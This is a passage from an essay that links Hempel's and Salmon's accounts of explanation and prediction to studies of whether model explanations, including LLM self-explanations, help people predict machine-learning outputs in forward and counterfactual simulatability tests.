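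Deducing the height of a standing pole from its shadow is a prediction in the broad sense that the first sub-thesis needed, which covers any inference from the known to the unknown. This answers a defender of the second sub-thesis who might object that nobody predicts the height of a pole that is already standing. Deducing last night's eclipse from the positions of the sun, earth and moon this morning is also a prediction in this sense, and Salmon notes that hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation of the eclipse. The broad sense therefore supports the first sub-thesis but allows counterexamples to the second. The narrow sense would not help the second much either, since a surveyor who measures the shadow today can predict that a tape measure will show 10 metres tomorrow.

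The usual diagnosis is that the D-N schema leaves out the direction of causation. The pole causes the shadow by blocking the light, and the shadow has no effect on the pole. The laws of optics relate the two lengths but don't show which depends on which.

Hempel discussed the same problem with a pendulum. One that is 100 centimetres long has a period of two seconds, meaning it takes two seconds to complete a full swing, and a simple formula gives either quantity from the other. People accept the length as an explanation of the period but not the period as an explanation of the length. Hempel thought this might reflect the idea that we can control the period by changing the length, but not the reverse. He found the idea questionable because we can also change the period at will, by changing the length, and while the pendulum stays in one place, we can't change either without changing the other.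 He concluded that common sense gives no clear grounds for accepting one deduction as an explanation and rejecting the other.

But the two quantities look interchangeable because the pendulum is assumed to stay in one place. On the moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the same pendulum would take nearly five seconds to swing but would still be 100 centimetres long. Likewise, if the sun sinks to 30 degrees, the flagpole's shadow grows to 17.3 metres while the pole stays at 10. If someone saws two metres off the pole and the sun is at 45 degrees, the shadow shrinks to 8 metres. Changing the pole changes the shadow, but we can also change the shadow in several ways that don't affect the pole.

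Hempel also worried that nobody had said clearly what it means for one thing to "bring about" another. Salmon's 1978 paper is partly an attempt to do so. He distinguishes causal processes, which can carry a mark from one place to another, from pseudo-processes, which cannot. If a car scrapes a stone wall, the scratch travels on with the car. If the wall bends the car's shadow, the shadow returns to its old shape once it has passed the wall. Salmon admits that technical details remain, but the distinction gives "bringing about" a meaning that we can check by experiment. It also gives the flagpole's causal story a direction, since the light travels past the pole to the ground.

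Bromberger tried to solve the problem while keeping deduction from laws. He suggested that why-questions arise when something departs from a general rule, and that the answer must come from a law stating the rule and its exceptions. "No pendulum has a period of two seconds unless it is 100 centimetres long" is such a law, so the length explains the period. The reverse, "No pendulum is 100 centimetres long unless it is swinging with a period of two seconds", is false, because a motionless pendulum can be that long. Similarly, the shadow's length can't explain the pole's height, because a 10-metre pole casts no shadow on a moonless night.

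This is ingenious, but it seems to depend on the wording of the rule. "No flagpole standing in 45-degree sunshine is 10 metres high unless it casts a 10-metre shadow" is true and appears to allow the wrong deduction again. According to Salmon, Paul Teller showed in 1974 that Bromberger's account fails even for the cases it was meant to cover.

A bad explanation can fit the schema even when it gets the direction of causation right. In another of Salmon's examples, John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills, no man who does so becomes pregnant, and therefore Jones does not become pregnant. The prediction is certain to come true, and the pills come before the outcome, as a cause should. But the pills are irrelevant, since Jones would not have become pregnant anyway. Salmon says that technical devices can exclude such cases from D-N explanation. The second sub-thesis would then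 need at least two amendments, one for relevance and one for causal direction, and predicting well would no longer be enough to satisfy it.

### Laplace's demon

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being, now known as Laplace's demon, that knows every law of nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment, and can therefore calculate the entire past and future. In a 1978 paper, Salmon asks whether the demon's scientific knowledge would still lack something.

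If explanations are arguments of Hempel's kind, Laplace's demon has an explanation of every future event as soon as it has predicted it. But it can also infer past events from the present state of the world, and nobody thinks the present explains the past. The mismatch between inference and explanation is greater for ordinary people, who have traces of the past but hardly any of the future. A newspaper story can give us details of a car crash that nobody could have predicted an hour before it, but the story did not cause the crash. We therefore infer earlier events from later ones more easily than the reverse, even though explanation runs from earlier to later. This made Salmon doubt that explanations are arguments.

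Salmon concluded that Laplace's demon might lack knowledge of "the mechanisms of production and propagation of structure in the world". He gives the example of the tides. Long before Newton, sailors knew how the tides varied with the position and phase of the moon and could use this to predict high water. They did not understand why the sea rose and fell until Newton supplied the link through gravity. Hempel could say that the sailors had an explanation of each tide and that Newton did the separate task of explaining the regularity behind it. Salmon rejects this division. He holds that if the regularity is not itself causal, the explanation of the event must include a causal explanation of the regularity.

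This is convincing for the sailors but less so for the demon. A being that knew all the laws and the position of every particle could presumably also calculate what would have happened if the moon had been somewhere else, or if someone had cut the flagpole in half. It is hard to say what it would be missing. Salmon seems to have reached a similar view, since Douglas quotes his later remark that the demon "would have no occasion to ask 'Why?'"

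### Prediction after the symmetry thesis

Most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s, and Douglas argues that they dropped prediction along with it. They developed rival theories, in which explaining means finding causes, unifying separate laws or describing mechanisms, and seldom asked how these related to prediction. She sees an early sign of the change in Hempel's 1965 reprint of the 1948 paper, where he left out the paragraph in which he and Oppenheim had traced the importance of explanation to its "potential predictive force".

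Hempel had dropped the claim that explanations matter *because* they help us predict. The omission fits the opening of his new essay in the same volume, where he traces science to two separate motives, the practical need to foresee and control events and a curiosity independent of that need. It does not show that he had lost interest in prediction, since the essay also defends the first sub-thesis at length.

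Douglas wants to restore that claim without the symmetry. She thinks the critics were right to reject the thesis, which required an explanation to predict the event it explains. She instead requires an explanation to help people think of further predictions that they can test. The reasoning need not be deductive. For instance, someone who thinks that low pressure brings rain will predict rain wherever the pressure is low, find that it doesn't always come, and learn that temperature and moisture matter too. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, the failed prediction led to the discovery of Neptune. Nobody could have predicted a patient's paresis from untreated syphilis, but that explanation does well by Douglas's standard because it implies that patients treated in time will not develop paresis.

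She also gives a reason to distrust explanations that make no predictions. She cites J. D. Trout's argument that a feeling of understanding can come from biases such as overconfidence and hindsight, so it is poor evidence that an explanation is right. New predictions provide a way to check the explanation.

Her paper is less clear about whether prediction is a mark of good explanations in general or only of scientific ones. She first says that we should judge the "explanatory strength" of an account by its ability to generate new predictions, which would make prediction a measure of how good any explanation is. She then restates this as a claim about what makes an explanation scientific. The difference matters in her own example, Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots. She calls such tales "marvelous explanatory stories" and denies only that they are scientific, because nothing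 testable follows from them. If the story really explains the spots, an explanation can do without predictions. If it only seems to explain them, then prediction is a requirement on explanation in general, and she has not argued for that. She says only that she suspects the features that make an explanation scientific are virtues elsewhere too.

Her arguments support the narrower claim. Everyday explanations often pass her test, but for uninteresting reasons. Scriven gave the example of a man who knocks a table with his knee, spills the ink and ruins the carpet. The explanation "I knocked over the ink" implies that there will be ink on the table and less in the bottle. We could check both predictions, but they aren't what makes the explanation good. In science, where several accounts may fit the known facts equally well, new predictions help researchers choose between them.

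Even in science, though, her test alone can't separate explanations from mere signs. The rule about barometers and storms yields a new prediction every time a barometer falls, and most of these predictions come true. Douglas calls the barometer a "lousy" explanation of the weather, but counting its successful predictions doesn't show why. Intervening does. If the falling needle explained the storm, holding the needle still should keep the storm away. If the shadow explained the height of the pole, shining a lamp on the shadow should make the pole shorter. If the pills explained why John Jones is not pregnant, he should be at risk when he stops taking them. All these predictions fail, which we couldn't have learned by observing the barometer, the shadow and John Jones without intervening.

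The tides do not fit this pattern. A sailor who believed that the moon governs the tides would have correctly predicted what the sea would do if the moon were moved, although nobody could move it to check. He would have identified the right cause without knowing how it worked. He could explain the tides only if naming the right cause is enough, and Salmon thought that it was not.

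## Forward simulation: people predict a model's outputs

Sailors learned to predict the tides by watching the sea, and people can learn to predict a machine-learning model by watching its outputs. Researchers who want to know whether explanations help therefore have to separate what people learn from the explanations from what they would have learned by watching anyway. Hase and Bansal designed a forward test that does this in four phases:

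1. Participants study 16 inputs, such as short film reviews. For each one they see the correct answer and the model's output, but no explanation.
2. They put these examples away and predict the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They return to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output on the same new inputs as in phase 2, still without explanations of those inputs.

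The simulatability gain is the accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2.

### Four controls

Earlier studies had used some of the same precautions, but Hase and Bansal were the first to combine four of them. One is to keep the explained inputs separate from the tested ones, which prevents label leakage. LIME, a widely used feature attribution method, shows how leakage happens. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For a review that called a film a cynical look at teenage boys, the LIME explanation came out like this:

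```
baseline                                     0.54
"look" +0.15, "best" +0.10                  +0.25
"cynical" -0.18, "they" -0.12,
"teenagers" -0.08                           -0.38
-------------------------------------------------
total evidence for a positive output         0.41
```

The total is below one half, so the model's output is almost certainly "negative". Anyone who sees this explanation during the test can give the right answer by reading the last line. A right answer reached this way doesn't show whether the person could predict the model's output on the next review.

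The predictions in phase 2 provide another control, an unexplained baseline that shows how much people learn from watching alone.

Hase and Bansal also made participants answer every question. If people can skip questions, narrow explanations look better than they are. Suppose a rule covers only 5 of 100 reviews but is always right about those. Someone who answers only when the rule applies scores 100%. If they also have to guess on the other 95, their expected score is about 52.5%.

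The remaining control is to balance the test between cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong. Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative and is right 90% of the time. A person who labels every review correctly will predict the model's output 90% of the time while knowing nothing about the model.

| | Ordinary sample | Balanced sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive review, model's output positive | 45 | 25 |
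| Positive review, model's output negative | 5 | 25 |
| Negative review, model's output negative | 45 | 25 |
| Negative review, model's output positive | 5 | 25 |
| Score of someone who always gives the true answer | 90% | 50% |
| Score of someone who always answers "positive" | 50% | 50% |

Subtracting a baseline does not fully solve this problem. A participant who starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, so most of the test items cannot show an improvement. An explanation might also raise the score by helping people work out the true answer, for instance by pointing to the most telling words in a review, without teaching them anything about the model. Neither problem matters much in a balanced sample, because there the true answer predicts the model's output no better than chance.

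Telling people to predict the model's answer rather than the correct one is not enough either. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* has people use a language model's self-explanations to predict its answers, and instructs them to give the robot's answer, not their own view of the correct one. But someone who has no idea where a model goes wrong can hardly do better than assume it is right.

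Half the examples in a balanced test are model mistakes, which may be rare in practice. The score therefore mostly measures whether people can tell when the model will be wrong, not how well they would predict it in everyday use.

Not every later study uses these controls. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, then saw explanations of the same texts and predicted the model's outputs. The researchers chose texts on which every method was 80% to 90% accurate, so participants could have scored over 80% by classifying the texts correctly. The explanations showed how much each concept contributed to each class, which may have revealed many of the other answers.

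### What Hase and Bansal found

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some students predicted the outputs of a neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Others predicted the outputs of one that used census records, a form of tabular data, to classify people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. The review network was right about 81% of the time, and the census network about 83%.

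Besides LIME, the study tested four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the output, such as "the review contains the word 'bittersweet'". The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that would reverse the output. A prototype model learns a set of reference cases for each class and gives a new input the class of the reference case it most resembles. Its explanation shows that case, along with any features that mattered a lot to the match. The prototype model is itself a network built to classify in this way, whereas LIME, Anchor and the decision boundary method explain an existing network. The composite method combines LIME with the other three.

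The study also included a counterfactual test, in which students predicted the model's output on each edited input twice, first without and then with an explanation of its output on the original input. A program edited the reviews by swapping a few words for similar ones, and the researchers chose the edits so that the output changed half the time.

The table gives the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. It groups the same responses in two ways. The first two columns combine the forward and counterfactual tests, and the last two combine reviews and census records.

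| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy before | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
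| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant: LIME's on tabular data and the prototype method's in the counterfactual test. No method produced a clear gain in the forward test when both kinds of data were combined.

The intervals are wide. LIME's true effect on tabular data could be anywhere from about 2 points to 20, and the effect of prototypes in the counterfactual test from 1 point to 18. Most of the other intervals also include gains of 10 points or more, so the study does not show that those methods are useless. The more than 2,000 responses came from only 39 test sessions, about four for each of the ten combinations of method and data. With twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, we would also expect one false positive on average even if no explanation helped anybody. I would therefore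 treat both gains as promising but not established. Human studies are hard to scale, as Poché and colleagues note, which is one reason many researchers now use language models as simulators instead.

Two of the counterfactual questions suggest when explanations help. In one, the model had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The LIME explanation attributed the classification mostly to "funny" and "moment", and the edited review kept both words but replaced "sucks" with "bothers". With LIME or prototype explanations, five of six answers correctly predicted that the output would stay positive, compared with three of six without them.

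The other review called a film "bittersweet", and the Anchor explanation gave that word as a sufficient condition for the positive output. The edited version replaced the word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and students could infer nothing from it. After seeing explanations of any kind, students answered this question correctly only 7 out of 13 times. The Anchor rule comes close to entailing the original output, so it does well by Hempel's standard, but it doesn't help people predict the output for a review that lacks the word.

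### Learning by watching

An earlier study, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), shows how much people can learn about a model without any explanation. The model, called Vicki, answers questions about pictures. Each of 280 online workers saw 100 pictures with the same question, such as "What room is this?" Some workers predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, while others predicted its exact answer out of 1,000 possible ones. In some groups, workers learned what Vicki had done after each of the first 50 pictures. Nobody received feedback on the last 50, which were the test.

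Workers predicted the model Vicki's exact answer 21.27% of the time without feedback and 51.11% of the time with it. Always guessing Vicki's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.43%. Feedback also made workers 13.09 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether Vicki would be right. They had learned, for example, that it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and that it couldn't count people accurately.

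None of the explanations the researchers tested made a significant difference to people's predictions, with or without feedback. They tested showing how confident Vicki was in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), which parts of the picture and question it gave most weight to, and heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which regions of an image contributed most to an output. Hase and Bansal later criticized the study for showing explanations of the tested pictures, but any leakage of Vicki's answers through those explanations would have made them look more useful.

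Like Salmon with his tasteless figs, the workers had seen enough past cases to predict the next one. Their accurate predictions don't show that they understood why Vicki gave its answers, unless we count 50 examples of those answers as an explanation.

### Seeing the whole formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) gave people the model itself, so their test is closer to simulatability in Lipton's sense. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. The model used either eight features or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw the weights and others did not. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded prediction, so only the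 presentation differed.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments and then saw twelve more. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group worked without a model.

People who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those who could see all eight weights of the larger model guessed worst, behind even people who saw no weights. An ideal reasoner would have found both formulas equally easy, but real people found the longer one less useful for prediction.

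Better simulation did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although they would have done better to follow it. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

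The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out that such apartments were unusual, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments.

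These results are compatible with using simulatability to measure how well people know the model. The formula explains why the model predicts a certain price, and people used it to predict that output. But it doesn't explain the apartment's actual value, so people can't tell from the formula alone that the model is wrong.

### Heatmaps for images

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected that the same students in Hase and Bansal's test always predicted first without explanations and then with them, so part of any improvement could come from practice. If so, LIME helped less than the measured gain suggests, and there was no clear gain elsewhere even with the benefit of practice. Colin and colleagues also thought that showing people the true labels could bias them.

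They therefore assigned each of their 1,150 participants to a single condition and left out the true labels. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs on seven new images without explanations, and repeated this twice with fresh examples. Some saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods while they studied, and others saw no heatmap. A third group saw heatmaps that marked visually striking regions and had nothing to do with the model, to test whether people simply pay more attention when given something that looks like an explanation.

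The researchers tested three models:

| Task | Accuracy in last session, no heatmap | With the most useful method overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 84.1% (Grad-CAM) |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 86.3% (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | No method clearly helped |

The husky model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. A heatmap that highlights the snow makes this nearly obvious. On the fox pictures, a heatmap might highlight the ears without showing whether their shape, size or colour mattered. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for, and so fail when the highlighted regions of the two classes look alike. Their measurements of visual similarity fit this account, though three tasks are limited evidence. The irrelevant heatmaps slightly lowered scores on the husky and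 fox tasks, so attention alone doesn't explain the benefit on the husky task.

A common automatic measure of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would help people. The measure removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and records how far the model's score falls. Some of the methods that did best on it were among the least useful.

### What has held up

Two studies from 2026 test these older findings with better controls. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) returned to tabular data, including the census records Hase and Bansal had used. Their 335 participants predicted AI outputs from five attributes per case. One group never received explanations, and the others trained with scores from LIME or SHAP, a similar method. Some saw only each attribute's importance, and the rest also saw which output it favoured.

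On test cases shown without explanations, people who had trained with either kind of score generally did significantly better than people who had never seen one, though the details varied between datasets. This supports Hase and Bansal's result for LIME on tabular data, with many more participants and separate groups. However, the researchers excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check, so the benefit may not extend to people who find such scores confusing. Participants who trained with explanations also predicted each training case twice, before and after seeing the scores, and this extra practice may explain some of their advantage.

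Participants did better still when they could see signed scores during the test, but partly because of leakage. In earlier interviews, people said they added up the bars on each side or went by the biggest one, which works for any case with bars, even for someone who knows nothing about wine or income. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) also compares ways of presenting a model's reasoning, using both the forward task and Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual task.

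Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked whether a heatmap has to be accurate to be useful. Their 200 participants saw curves and predicted whether an AI would call each one "Class A" or "Class B". There was no AI. The researchers had hidden a peak in every Class A curve and a valley in every Class B curve, among random bumps of about the same size. The heatmaps marked where the hidden feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants could see them during the test without learning the answer. The researchers shifted the heatmaps to cover all or only part of the hidden feature.

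| Share of heatmap on the right region | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | Participants who could state the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy clearly dropped when the overlap fell to 70%, but the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. So faithfulness does affect people's accuracy, even though Colin and colleagues found no sign of it. The two results are compatible because the methods that Colin and colleagues compared also differed in how complicated their heatmaps looked, whereas Baer and colleagues changed only the position.

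With perfect heatmaps (full overlap), 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of 20 predictions right, but many of the others stayed near chance, even though their explanations were just as correct. A failed prediction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation was wrong.

When Baer and colleagues asked the 23 accurate predictors what pattern the AI used, only 12 named the peaks and valleys. Nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. These 11 probably weren't just lucky, since someone guessing would get 16 or more out of 20 right only about 6 times in 1,000. Perhaps they had learned to recognize the shapes without being able to describe them, which is a kind of understanding. But Hempel took explanations to be arguments made of statements, and by that standard almost half of the accurate predictors could not explain the outputs, because they could not state the rule.

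### Why ratings and accuracy come apart

People's ratings of an explanation don't always match how much it helps them predict a model, though collecting ratings would take much less work than testing predictions. Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". On tabular data, the composite explanations got the second-highest average rating, 5.10, but raised accuracy by only 0.33 points. Prototypes got the lowest, 4.20, even though only they produced a clear gain in the counterfactual test.

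Students who rated an explanation higher were not detectably more likely to predict correctly, but the data don't rule out a quite useful gain. For film reviews, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 5.2.

Later studies suggest that ratings contain some information, but not much. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 people answer questions with advice from a virtual agent, accompanied by one of seven kinds of explanation or none. People rated some kinds as significantly more explainable than others, but the kind of explanation made no significant difference to their accuracy. Individual ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.15) and more strongly with trust in the agent (0.56). The questionnaire included statements about simulatability, such as "I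 could not follow the agent's decision-making process", so it recorded whether people believed they could simulate the agent. The study did not test whether they could, because their task was to answer the questions correctly.

Baer and colleagues did test this, and found average correlations of at most 0.24 between ratings and accuracy. With the 70% heatmaps, accuracy was barely above chance, yet 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed. Ratings tracked accuracy only when the heatmaps were perfect, and even then mainly among people who were already predicting well.

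One reason for the gap is that people can find an explanation satisfying just because they were given one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age at which to claim a US Social Security pension, as determined by an online calculator. After each practice case, one group got explanations with new information about how the calculator's answer depended on the case. Another got "placebic" explanations, which sounded like explanations but contained nothing new. A third got no explanations. In the test afterward, the informative explanations led to significantly better choices than the placebic ones, which did no better than none. But people found the two kinds about equally satisfying.

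Ratings and tests can also measure different things. A student who rates a LIME explanation judges whether it accounts for one output, while the test covers other outputs. The applicant who hears "your debt was too high" may reasonably feel that this answers the question and still be unable to say what would happen with a debt of 13. In that case the rating isn't mistaken, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation extends to new cases.

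This defense does not work for the placebic explanations, because they did not account for the original case either. Hempel required an explanation to give people adequate reason to say "That explains it", and a rating shows only that they would say it.

People also seldom find out that they have misunderstood, because reading an explanation doesn't show them whether their next prediction would be wrong. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Chromik and others in which people overestimated how well they understood a model after reading explanations of individual outputs. When they were then tested on the model, they lowered their ratings of their own understanding.

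## Counterfactual simulation: predicting the answer to a changed input

In the forward tests, people studied explanations for many inputs before predicting the outputs for new ones. In a counterfactual test, a person reads a single explanation for one input, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input.

Predicting a model's answer to a changed input is a harder test of an explanation than predicting its original output, which the explanation usually reveals. The reader needs a rule that applies to other cases, and that rule can be wrong even when the original answer was right. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. As Chen and colleagues point out, a reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, both answers are right, but the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

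### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues were the first to run such tests on explanations in free-form prose. They treat what the reader learns from an explanation as a mental model, a function h that maps each new input x′ either to a predicted output or to ⊥, which stands for "cannot tell". A language model writes new questions that a reader could probably answer from the explanation. The researchers discard those for which h gives ⊥, call the remaining set C*, and compute two scores from it:

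```
               number of x' in C* where h(x') = model's output on x'
precision  =   -----------------------------------------------------
                            number of x' in C*

generality =   1 - average similarity between two questions in C*
```

Precision is the share of the reader's predictions that come true. Generality is higher when the explanation supports predictions about more varied questions.

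In their main example, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country, that for religious reasons people there don't commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't. The table adds three invented questions to show how the scores work.

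| Changed question | Reader's prediction | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | Yes | No |
| Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca? (invented) | Yes | Yes |
| Is it hard to find ham in Riyadh? (invented) | Yes | Yes |
| Is it hard to find a hotel in Casablanca? (invented) | Cannot tell | Not counted |

Two of the three predictions are right, so precision is 2/3. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions. One of the researchers' measures of similarity is the number of content words that two questions share, divided by the number of different content words across the two. The pork belly and pepperoni questions share "hard", "find" and "Casablanca" out of six words, which gives 0.50. The other two pairs give 0.29 and 0.33. The average is 0.37, so generality is 0.63.

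A good explanation applies to many questions and leads to correct predictions about them. "Muslims do not consume pork" applies to fewer questions than "humans do not consume meat", but the second would lead to many wrong predictions if the model doesn't act on it. The generality score is only a rough measure because it depends on how the questions are worded. If the ham question had also been about Casablanca, generality would have fallen from 0.63 to 0.47.

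People also disagree about when to answer "cannot tell". One model's explanation for why monkeys do not outlive humans was that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this explanation let them predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because it shows that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it didn't, because it gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. To reduce such disagreements, Chen and colleagues introduced their entailment rule, which counts a question only if the explanation implies an answer to it. Their annotators still agreed only moderately.

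### Convincing explanations that predict no better

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. The first was StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The second was choosing the more helpful of two replies to an online post. The models explained their answers either with a chain of thought, which is written before the answer, or with a post-hoc explanation, which is written after it. People made the predictions for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 made them for the second task.

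| Precision | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing a reply | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Chen and colleagues had expected chains of thought to be more precise, because the model produces its answer after writing them, but found no clear difference. They consider 80% low for a choice between two answers. They add on their conference poster that the models' explanations were far less precise than those people wrote.

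To check that the test could detect bad explanations, researchers took questions a model had originally answered correctly and made it justify the answer it had not chosen. Readers who relied on these forced explanations did worse than chance, with a precision of 38.2%, compared with 83.4% for the model's normal explanations.

However, precision doesn't show how well readers would have predicted the model without the explanation. On StrategyQA, the models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did equally well on the changed questions, a reader who knew the right answers would have predicted the models' answers about 76% of the time, nearly as often as readers with explanations did. The result for choosing replies is more impressive, because precision averaged 89% even though the models picked the reply that people preferred only 67% of the time. Knowing which reply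 people preferred would not have been enough to predict the models that well.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent. Among four explanations of the same question, plausibility had almost no relation to precision (the correlations were 0.012 and 0.021 on two standard measures). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at almost 0.4, so the ratings weren't just noise. The researchers concluded that training models to write explanations that people approve of may not make them more precise.

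That conclusion fits the weak link between ratings and accuracy in the forward tests, but the near-zero correlation probably understates the relationship. The researchers generated ten questions per StrategyQA explanation but could use only about six. A precision score based on six yes/no answers is very noisy, and noise in either measure lowers a correlation.

### Open-ended answers

Nobody could read an explanation of how a model summarized one article and predict the exact wording of its summary of another. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore let the reader predict a set of possible outputs instead of a single one. Suppose the explanation is that a summary should include the key event, and the new article is about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics. The reader's prediction is then the set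 of summaries that include the ceremony.

To score an explanation, GPT-4 Turbo splits it into small pieces of information. People then check whether all the pieces apply to the new input and what share of them appear in the new output. If an explanation has five pieces and the new summary contains four, precision is 0.8. For medical advice, the new question has to include all the details about the patient, such as a runny nose that has lasted three months, and precision is the share of the old suggestions that reappear in the new answer.

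| Task | New inputs the explanation applied to | Generality (chain of thought / post-hoc) | Precision (chain of thought / post-hoc) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News summaries | 74 of 76 | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.81 / 0.89 |
| Medical advice | 52 of 90 | 0.20 / 0.26 | 0.51 / 0.59 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the test suits skill-based tasks, such as summarizing, better than knowledge-based tasks, such as giving medical advice. Hase and Potts (2026) reached a similar view in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, after training on this kind of score brought no improvement on a broad exam of factual knowledge.

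The explanations may contribute little to the high precision for news. Most readers would expect a summary to include the key event without being told, and the formula doesn't subtract what they would have guessed anyway.

The low precision for medical advice also has more than one possible cause. A new patient may have every symptom the explanation lists but also be pregnant, which could rightly change the advice. The explanation then puts the patient in too broad a class, which is the problem Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity was meant to solve. Such an explanation is incomplete, but it may still be a true account of the advice to the first patient.

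The researchers attribute the lower precision to the model not following its own explanations. As evidence, they report that precision rose to 1.00 when the model was given the original explanation along with the new question. But the model might then repeat the old suggestions whether or not they suit the new patient.

### With and without the explanation

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* adds the missing baseline by having people and language-model judges predict a model's answers to changed StrategyQA questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Three language models wrote some of the changed questions. The researchers made others with four kinds of controlled edit, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation.

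In the human study, 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers. Each row below covers 100 questions.

| Changed question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Assumption reversed ("If there were no king of France but a president...") | 36% | 40% | +4 |
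| Context added ("Given that this animal is a large wild tiger...") | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Key term replaced ("car" becomes "sports car") | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Quantity changed ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

Overall, people made about 14 more correct predictions about GPT-4 out of 700 when they had the explanations, which may well be chance. The explanations raised their confidence much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

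The kind of question affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% depending on the kind of question. When the edit reversed an assumption, people did worse than chance even with the explanation.

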